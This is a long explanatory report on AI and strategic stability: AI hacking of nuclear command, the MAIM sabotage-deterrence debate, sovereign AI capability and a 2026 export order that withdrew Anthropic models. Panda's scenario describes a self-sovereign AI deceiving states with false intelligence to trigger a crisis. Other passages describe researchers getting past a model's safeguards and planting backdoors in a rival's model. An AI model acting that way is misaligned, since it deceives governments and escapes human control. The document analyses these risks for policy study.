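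Current US missile defences could not reliably stop all the missiles from even one submarine that escaped. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at every incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles, with a 96% chance of stopping each. Russia's newest missile submarines carry 16 missiles, and each missile can carry several warheads.

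### How certain a leader would have to be

A small chance of missing each weapon adds up to a much larger chance of missing at least one. Suppose the victim has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of sinking all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, leaving about a one in three chance that at least one survives. With 200 mobile launchers and a 99% chance of destroying each, the probability of destroying them all is only about 13%.

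Hacking could change this calculation because attacks on different weapons might not succeed or fail independently. A single exploit might stop the victim from sending any orders, in which case no weapon that depended on those orders would fire, but if the exploit failed, they all would. A president who ordered the attack would be risking the country on a program that nobody had run against its real target.

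Lalwani asks how a president would react to hearing that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and then be willing to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such a strike.

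How much certainty a leader needs is partly a political question. Many academic experts think that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long placed more value on limiting the damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. On that view, malware that kept even a few dozen missiles on the ground could be worth having, and it might make a threat to escalate more believable.

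Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that their conclusion depends on how quickly states adapt. If AI improved faster than a rival could build decoys or repair its networks, the rival might be vulnerable for a while and might not know it. A state that used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collected would not need to launch new satellites, so its rival would see nothing change.

### Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test

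At a hearing on 11 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it had taken hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

The Senate Banking Committee's notice for *AI and the American Dream* (2026) describes an open hearing on innovation, affordability and American dominance. The four witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and a research institute. None represented the NSA or Cyber Command, so Rudd was not there to confirm or correct the remark. An open hearing was also a poor place to discuss a classified test. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Rudd had told Warner about the test in a private briefing, and Warner was arguing that the government should test frontier models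 faster before their release.

An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the test together under Project Glasswing. The model identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. So although Warner said the model "broke into" systems, it may only have found possible ways in. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

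Neither account identifies the systems. "Classified systems" could mean anything from an office network for secret documents to the computers that control a satellite, and nobody has said publicly that the systems included nuclear command. It is also unclear how many systems "almost all" refers to, whether defenders were trying to stop the model, and what access it had at the start.

The last of these matters most for nuclear command. The American government keeps its main classified networks separate from the public internet, so the testers presumably gave the model a way in or a copy of the software to study. A foreign attacker would have to get either one without help. The test is good evidence that classified software contains many flaws that AI can find quickly, and it gave the agencies a chance to repair them. But it is not evidence that Mythos could stop a launch order, which would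 require disabling several different links at the right moment.

### Secret access and false confidence

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explained in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) why a successful intrusion into nuclear command could endanger even the intruder. The intruder has to keep its access secret, as with any other network, so the rival still believes its weapons work and acts on that belief.

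Suppose nuclear states A and B are in a crisis. A's hackers are inside B's command network, and A's leaders think there is only a 10% chance that B could retaliate after a strike. B doesn't know about the intrusion and puts the chance at 90%. A would back down if it thought the chance was above 30%. B assumes A shares its estimate, so it expects A to back down. A expects B to back down because A thinks B is nearly defenceless. Both stand firm, and each has good reason to think the other is bluffing.

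If A had built more missiles instead, B could have counted them and become more careful. But A can't tell B about the hackers without risking the advantage they give it. The same difficulty weakens threats to close ports, though a misunderstanding about nuclear arsenals could lead to nuclear war.

Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest between states with very unequal hacking skills, such as the United States and North Korea. In 2017 The New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Several missiles failed in tests, but outsiders could not tell whether the attacks or poor engineering had caused the failures. A large lead in AI could create a similar gap in hacking skills between a producer state and nuclear states such as Pakistan.

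A could also be the one that is wrong. Its hackers have never tested their malware on B's real network, so B's true chance of retaliating might be 60%. A would then stand firm because of malware that might not work, while B's confidence would be at least partly justified. Secret access can therefore make war more likely even if it would do nothing to prevent retaliation.

### Spying that looks like an attack

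A war could also begin because a government mistakes espionage for the first stage of a nuclear strike. Armed forces often use the same satellites, radars and communication networks for nuclear and ordinary operations. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks, sensors and platforms feed or could feed into the nuclear system. He thinks the line between nuclear and ordinary systems is even less clear in some other nuclear states.

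Suppose state A breaks into state B's military satellite network during a border war to find out where B's tanks are going. B also uses this network to send orders to its mobile missile launchers. When B's engineers discover the intrusion, they cannot tell whether A intends to copy messages or block them, because the same access allows both. James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, warned of this danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Russia's published nuclear doctrine makes the danger more serious, because its conditions for using nuclear weapons include attacks that would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces.

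B might respond by sending its launchers out of their garrisons or letting local commanders fire without orders from the capital. Both steps would help its weapons survive, but A could take them as preparations to attack. Winter-Levy points out that these steps also make accidents more likely. Pimpale expects that fear of a rival's progress in AI will be enough to make states shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning.

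Nuclear warning systems have failed dangerously without being hacked. In one case, which Pimpale dates to 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the middle of the night reporting that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. If engineers had found an intruder in the warning system that week, he would have had an extra reason to doubt both the warning and the correction.

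AI agents could make such misunderstandings more common. An agent that moves to any machine it can reach may enter a network with nuclear functions that its operators never meant to touch. Several models reached real outside systems by mistake during security tests in the summer of 2026. A government that found a foreign agent in its missile network would have little reason to believe the intrusion was accidental.

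### A third party starts the crisis

Somebody outside the dispute could also start the crisis. Strategists call a war between two nuclear states "catalytic" if a third party deliberately causes or escalates it. In these theories, the third party has usually been a smaller state, an ally or a terrorist group, and it may want only a crisis, not a war. In the 1980s South Africa planned to reveal its secret nuclear weapons in an emergency so that the United States would step in to help.

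In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), the nuclear weapons expert Ankit Panda suggests that the third party could be a "self-sovereign" AI, one that earns or steals enough money to pay for its own computing power. No single company could then shut it down by switching off its computers. The AI would not have to seek a nuclear war or access a nuclear system. For example, if two nuclear states were trying to regulate the computing power it relied on, it might benefit from a crisis that distracted them.

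In one of Panda's scenarios, the AI poses as an independent analyst of satellite images and other public evidence. It publishes accurate reports about state B's missiles for a long time, until state A's intelligence agencies trust it. During a crisis it publishes convincing but false evidence that B has moved warheads to a forward base, and A raises its nuclear alert level. Panda admits that the scenario assumes A is not using AI to check the evidence. A would probably also check its own satellite images, though it might not have recent ones of the base. In other scenarios the AI pays a militia to start fighting on a disputed border or sends false messages from one government to the other.

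No one has publicly identified an AI system that supports itself in this way, and Panda says only that we are probably getting closer to one. In the most believable of his scenarios, which also requires the least capability from the AI, State A finds an AI agent in its networks during a crisis, can't prove who is running it, and concludes that it belongs to State B. The agent would not need a plan to cause a crisis, and a criminal's agent could have the same effect.

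People have already made this kind of mistake about human hackers. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The intruders were two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker who was coaching them.

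## Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

A state can also use its hackers to sabotage a rival's AI projects. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that comes close to dominating others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project, first by hacking and in the end by force.

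The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than today's hacking models and vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade's work would take a year. A state with a small lead at the start could finish far ahead, perhaps with a working missile shield or a way to destroy another country's infrastructure by hacking. Its rivals would be in danger whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it, so they would have reason to act early.

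### From spying to missile strikes

The threatened actions form an escalation ladder, with each step more severe than the last. The first step is spying, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a zero-day in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The next is covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with the training data, or hackers could make chips fail and spoil the training so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong by accident, which helps hide the sabotage. If covert sabotage fails, the state can attack openly, for example by deleting code or shutting down a data centre's cooling. After that it can bomb data centres or their power stations, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

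Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists, because the great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, but they think states must work to maintain it. In their view, each side should understand the other's escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. Data centres should be far from cities, as missile silos were. States should avoid fortifying them, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed exposed. States should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. AI inspectors might one day read secret code and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model.

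### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under nuclear deterrence, states accept that a rival has nuclear weapons and threaten to punish it for using them. Under MAIM, they threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it produces a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

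A formal model helps explain why retaliation might come too late. In its nuclear case, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a state that would gain V from a first strike that destroyed its rival's arsenal. The strike succeeds with probability π. If it fails, the state suffers damage D, and it pays a fixed cost I either way. It is indifferent between striking and waiting when

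πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D at 1,000 and I at 10, a strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense only if V is above about 122, and one with a 10% chance only if V is above 9,100. The rival's ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting the better choice.

In the model, the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, has no second strike. The winner either dominates the loser completely or loses control of its AI and ruins both states. The lack of a second strike is a strong assumption. If submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack using superintelligence, the loser could still retaliate and would have less reason to sabotage the winner beforehand.

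One advantage of prevention over retaliation is that it doesn't require attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back, no matter who would carry out the sabotage. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

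### Seeing progress and drawing a line

MAIM requires rivals to see how far a project has got. Its supporters think they can, because satellites can spot frontier data centres and AI companies have poor security. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, objects that counting chips and buildings doesn't reveal improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built with far less money and hardware than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Closer spying would help, but a spy who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too.

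Rivals must also recognise when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, but a recursion, unlike a missile launch, may have no obvious beginning. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), adds that a model trained to program well will also be better at AI research, and that even its developers can't predict by how much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of a recursion are arguably visible already, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work in AI.

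Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can still work, citing American warnings against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The point about vagueness is fair, but a rival might not notice a recursion the way everyone would notice a blackout.

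Their other reply is that mild sabotage can itself show a rival what the attacker will not tolerate. This works only if the victim knows it was sabotage. Deniability makes covert sabotage safe for the attacker, but it also makes it a poor warning. If a training run fails in a way that looks like a faulty chip, the developer will replace the chip and carry on.

Inspections would solve much of this, but MIRI argues that the plan for getting them is circular. A state would demand inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when the threat is justified. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but drawing the line there would also delay useful AI.

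### Stopping the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think a determined state could stop almost any AI project. No above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Saboteurs could also get in during construction.

Critics think sabotage would mostly delay AI projects. Developers watch training closely and can return to the last good version of a model. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept going at a slower pace. According to Mazarr, neither country could bomb hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

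A state might sabotage a rival more subtly by undermining its trust in its own AI models. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that China could plant a hidden backdoor in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The US government might then be afraid to use the model for military work, where the government would need it most.

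Hacking an AI company may also get harder as companies use their own models to find and repair security flaws. A state that has fallen behind has the strongest motive for sabotage, so its hackers would often be attacking a developer with better AI than theirs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

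Sabotage that usually works might still not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, observe that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and sabotage would stop it nine times out of ten. Trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the state tries. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter it, unless the saboteur also threatened something besides the project. Such a threat would be deterrence by punishment, with a higher risk of war.

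Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because the state would have to divert money from research to protection and might choose a less alarming method than a full recursion. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is much weaker than the original claim that a state must expect rivals to disable its project.

### A secret project in ten data centres

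Concealment weakens the threat of sabotage at every stage. In a hypothetical case, State B has 40 large data centres serving ordinary customers and secretly uses ten of them, joined by fast cables, to train a superintelligence. State A's satellites can see all 40 buildings but not what the chips inside are computing.

A first has to decide whether B has a secret project. Its analysts start with a 10% suspicion, then notice warning signs such as unusual chip purchases and scientists who have stopped publishing. They think these signs would appear 80% of the time if there were a project and 20% of the time if there weren't. The chance that B has a project is now 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If A attacks whenever it sees such signs, it will attack a country with no project more than two times out of three, but if it waits until it is certain, it may act too late to stop a real one.

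Next, A has to find the right buildings. Say its spies have a 60% chance of identifying each of the ten sites, and an attack on an identified site has a 70% chance of disabling it, so each site has a 42% chance of being disabled. If B needs six sites to continue, A must disable at least five to stop the project. Assuming the outcomes are independent, the probability of that also happens to be about 42%. If the spies also wrongly suspect one in ten of the other 30 data centres, A will attack about three that have nothing to do with the project.

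When A decides to attack, the chance that B has a project and that the attack stops it is 0.31 × 0.42, or about 13%. If B had openly put everything in one place, a single attack would have had a 70% chance of stopping the project. B can make the same calculation, so it has less to fear from A's threat.

Dispersing a project across many sites slows training, because the sites must keep exchanging data, and a large staff makes secrecy harder. A defender of the proposal, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states might agree to concentrate their computing power so that everyone stays vulnerable. That could work between states that both want the standoff to last, but a state planning a secret project might sign the agreement and cheat.

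### Risking a war

Even if a state sees the danger in time, it will sabotage a rival's project only if it prefers a possible war to falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think war would become more likely if the rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, just as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia,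 might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

The leader could also attack, though MAIM's supporters mostly worry about a laggard attacking a leader. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one.

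Delaney puts rough probabilities on the whole argument, with the United States ahead and China threatening sabotage:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| If so, China attacks, delaying American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by his own definition the attacks alone would do that, and the chance that they happen is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that the attacks happen and the United States then gives in. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and he gives good reasons to doubt each. For example, many influential people in China don't expect language models to lead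 to superintelligence, and others may think China can catch up by stealing the American model.

### Policy in 2026

No government had publicly adopted MAIM by late 2026. According to Mazarr, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Armed forces may still have secret plans to attack data centres, since preparing such options is part of their job.

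Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would disperse, hide and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A believer in MAIM would see hidden and hardened data centres as preparations for a bid for dominance. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state could take over.

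The United States has also never declared what it would do if a foreign state stole the parameters of an American AI model or attacked an American data centre, and no office is responsible for deciding. Because private companies own the models, a rival may assume that the government would not respond. More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI as the most important proposal, but it was not on the list of the ten most cost-effective.

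Gekker and colleagues want a detailed, largely secret policy for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning. Punishments could include economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties, in proportion to the attack. The policy would also have to cover cases where the accused state denies responsibility, because American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major hack but have more trouble proving it in public.

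Such a policy would punish the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Delaney points out that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want AI companies to have less than the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch them and use hacking instead of missiles. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep terrorists from obtaining their models. A network open enough for Chinese intelligence to enter would probably be open to skilled criminals as well.

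## What sovereign AI capability is and which states can have it

Premise 5 is that a state without its own AI depends on the states that have it. But a state can own some parts of an AI system and depend on other states for the rest. Britain has a supercomputer, Isambard-AI, that can run large models, but its chips are American. British customers also lost access to Anthropic's best models, along with everyone else, in June 2026.

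### Six layers

The table divides an AI system into six layers. Most of the costs come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who offer them as rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | What control means in a cyber crisis | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state can add or replace hardware without a foreign supplier's consent | Tens of billions of dollars, if a state could build the industry at all |
| Data centres | No foreign company can close the state's account or put other customers first | $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips, nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt site |
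| Trained models | The state can train a better model when its old one is no longer good enough | Hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier in 2026, perhaps $1–3 billion by late 2027 |
| Running models | Defenders can keep using a model whatever its developer or another government decides | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data | Network maps, logs and reports of flaws stay out of foreign hands | Modest, mainly for legal work and institutions |
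| Skilled people | The state can test models, adapt them and check what they find | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

A chip shortage does its damage slowly. If a supplier stops deliveries during a crisis, the chips already in a country's data centres keep working, so its defenders still have their tools but can't add computing capacity. No country controls the whole chip supply chain. Even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan and on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML.

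A model that runs on a foreign company's servers can disappear much faster. An analyst could lose it halfway through tracing an intruder.

Running the model at home removes that danger, but it also gives an enemy a target. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Services failed across the region. A small state that puts all its AI in one building would be easy to disarm in this way.

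Control over data matters because defenders have to give a model information about their weaknesses to get help with them. Anthropic requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A foreign ministry that used Fable 5 to check its software could therefore leave records of its flaws with an American company for a month.

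The other layers are of little use without skilled people. A shortage of people who can check reported flaws is already delaying repairs to open-source software.

### Why so few states can train a frontier model

Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August 2026 that many states could run good models themselves, but that none outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training frontier models. Those two countries have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

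Catching up with the frontier is hard because the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Better algorithms make it easy to stay only a little behind, since they halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every eight months, or cut it by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

Suppose a frontier training run costs $500 million today. If that cost grows 3.5 times a year, a frontier run a year ago cost about $143 million. If the cost of reproducing a given model falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, a state could now reproduce that older model for about $50 million, or about a tenth of the cost of a current frontier run. The cost of staying a year behind also grows 3.5 times a year, so next year it would be nearly $180 million. The calculation leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the leaders' unpublished methods, which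 a newcomer may be unable to buy.

An older model is good enough for much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches are most urgent. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that such a capability is "a floor, not parity", and the Zero Energy tests support them. A defender who checked the network in those tests only with GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that it was safe from the model's successor.

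CNAS's index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China contained 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Most concern data centres and computing power. Two-fifths of the countries have only one project, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. The investment totals include money that governments have announced but not spent.

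More than three-fifths of the tracked projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% in the months after April 2026. A project with only domestic partners can still depend on foreign hardware, so this rise may not mean growing independence. For example, the index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a South Korean model, but SK Telecom trained it on more than a thousand American chips.

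More countries are also training models from scratch, which now accounts for about 40% of the model projects. According to CNAS, all of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Models trained from scratch can still be useful for work that has to stay private. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted a Swiss model to translate confidential documents, and it translates them better than an American open-weight model does.

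### Measuring sovereignty in zettaFLOPS

Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories offer a way to measure a state's position. They compare AI with air power. A country that buys foreign fighter aircraft depends on the seller, and one that flies from another country's airfields may find them closed when it needs them.

The model calculates a nation's computing power by adding up the capacity of its data centres, which are filled with standard cabinets. Each cabinet holds 32 AI chips, and each chip is capable of four petaFLOPS, or four quadrillion calculations a second. The national total is given in zettaFLOPS, each equal to a million petaFLOPS.

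The rest of the model describes what makes this total grow or stall. Growth creates demand for chips, electricity, water, training data and skilled workers. These take different amounts of time to supply, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait years for a power station. Growth starts fast and levels off when one of these runs short. Foreign suppliers can delay the shortage, and an adversary can hasten it by attacking a power line or stirring up local opposition to a data centre. The model consists of cause-and-effect diagrams, and Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned it into a simulation that makes numerical forecasts.

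They measure national power by total computing power and by the number of frontier models a country has in the latest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations. Sovereignty is then the share of that power that comes from the country's own sources:

computing share = sovereign zettaFLOPS / total zettaFLOPS

model share = sovereign frontier models / all frontier models available to the country

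The paper's supplement lists ten large American data centres, which together provide about 11.3 zettaFLOPS. Woodward and Rogoyski put Britain's public AI computers at 21 exaFLOPS, or 0.021 zettaFLOPS. On these incomplete figures, the United States has more than 500 times as much computing power. Both figures are theoretical maximums. Clancy and Naugle assume that computers running models are busy 40% of the time and that slow memory limits them to 10% of their rated speed, so they deliver only 4% of the maximum. This reduces both countries' figures by the same proportion.

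The shares are less informative. If Britain used only its public computers, its computing share would be 0.021 / 0.021, or 100%, the same as America's. If it also rented 0.1 zettaFLOPS from foreign companies, its share would fall to 0.021 / 0.121, or 17%, although it would have nearly six times as much computing power. The share makes sense only alongside total computing power, and in this example it also doesn't reflect Isambard-AI's reliance on American chips.

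On models the difference is starker. Britain's share is zero, because Google DeepMind, though founded in London, belongs to the American company Alphabet.

For cyber defence, Britain's position is better than the ratio of 500 to one implies. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 for running Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models. If scientists gave up their time on the machine, it could run about 85 copies of the model, each serving several analysts at once.

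The United States scores close to 100% on both shares. But a national total counts the government and the companies as one owner, even though they were in open conflict in June 2026.

### The licensing order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 12 June.

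At 5.21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Businesses that used them through the big cloud companies lost access too.

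The legal basis for the restriction was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export unless they also received the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the restriction covered all foreigners. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

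The government's reasons are still disputed. Anthropic says the letter, which is not public, gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests, and that every model the company tried could also write the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers. Tech Policy Press mentions that officials may also have feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy it. That would better explain the order, but the account rests on a single source.

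On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its partners at home and abroad. Foreign cyber defenders therefore regained Fable 5, the model with the strongest safeguards, while still waiting for Mythos 5, the model meant for their work.

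Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for testing them. In August the administration told the leading developers that it would review new models before release, according to a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

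Access came back quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a government that has used such a power once to use it again, though they consider the possibility that officials in a hurry made a mistake. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told the other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Matthew Ferren, the former Defense Department official who wrote it, also thinks the restrictions wasted time that defenders could have used to repair software before China had a similar model.

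### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The export order also affected an American intelligence agency, the NSA. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two anonymous sources who said that parts of the agency had lost the model. One cause was the order, which was a restriction on foreigners but had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model.

The NSA's red teams attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that these teams no longer had access to Mythos because their authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

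Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA. Engadget's *The NSA is reportedly using Anthropic's new model Mythos* says that President Trump ordered all agencies in February to stop using the company's services after it refused to give up certain limits on military use. According to Small Wars Journal, the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon told Congress that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) notes that until recently the company had provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

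This dispute doesn't seem to have caused the NSA to lose access in June. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agency was using Mythos Preview in April while the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

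A producer state can therefore depend on a company much as other states depend on a producer state, but it has more ways to respond, since it can regulate the company or buy from its domestic competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Trump's June memorandum, which calls for several suppliers, matches their advice to countries that depend on the United States.

### Why Europe built its own GPS

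Europe has paid before to build its own alternative to a free American service, the GPS satellite navigation system. The American government deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo, in 2002, and it began offering services in 2016. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

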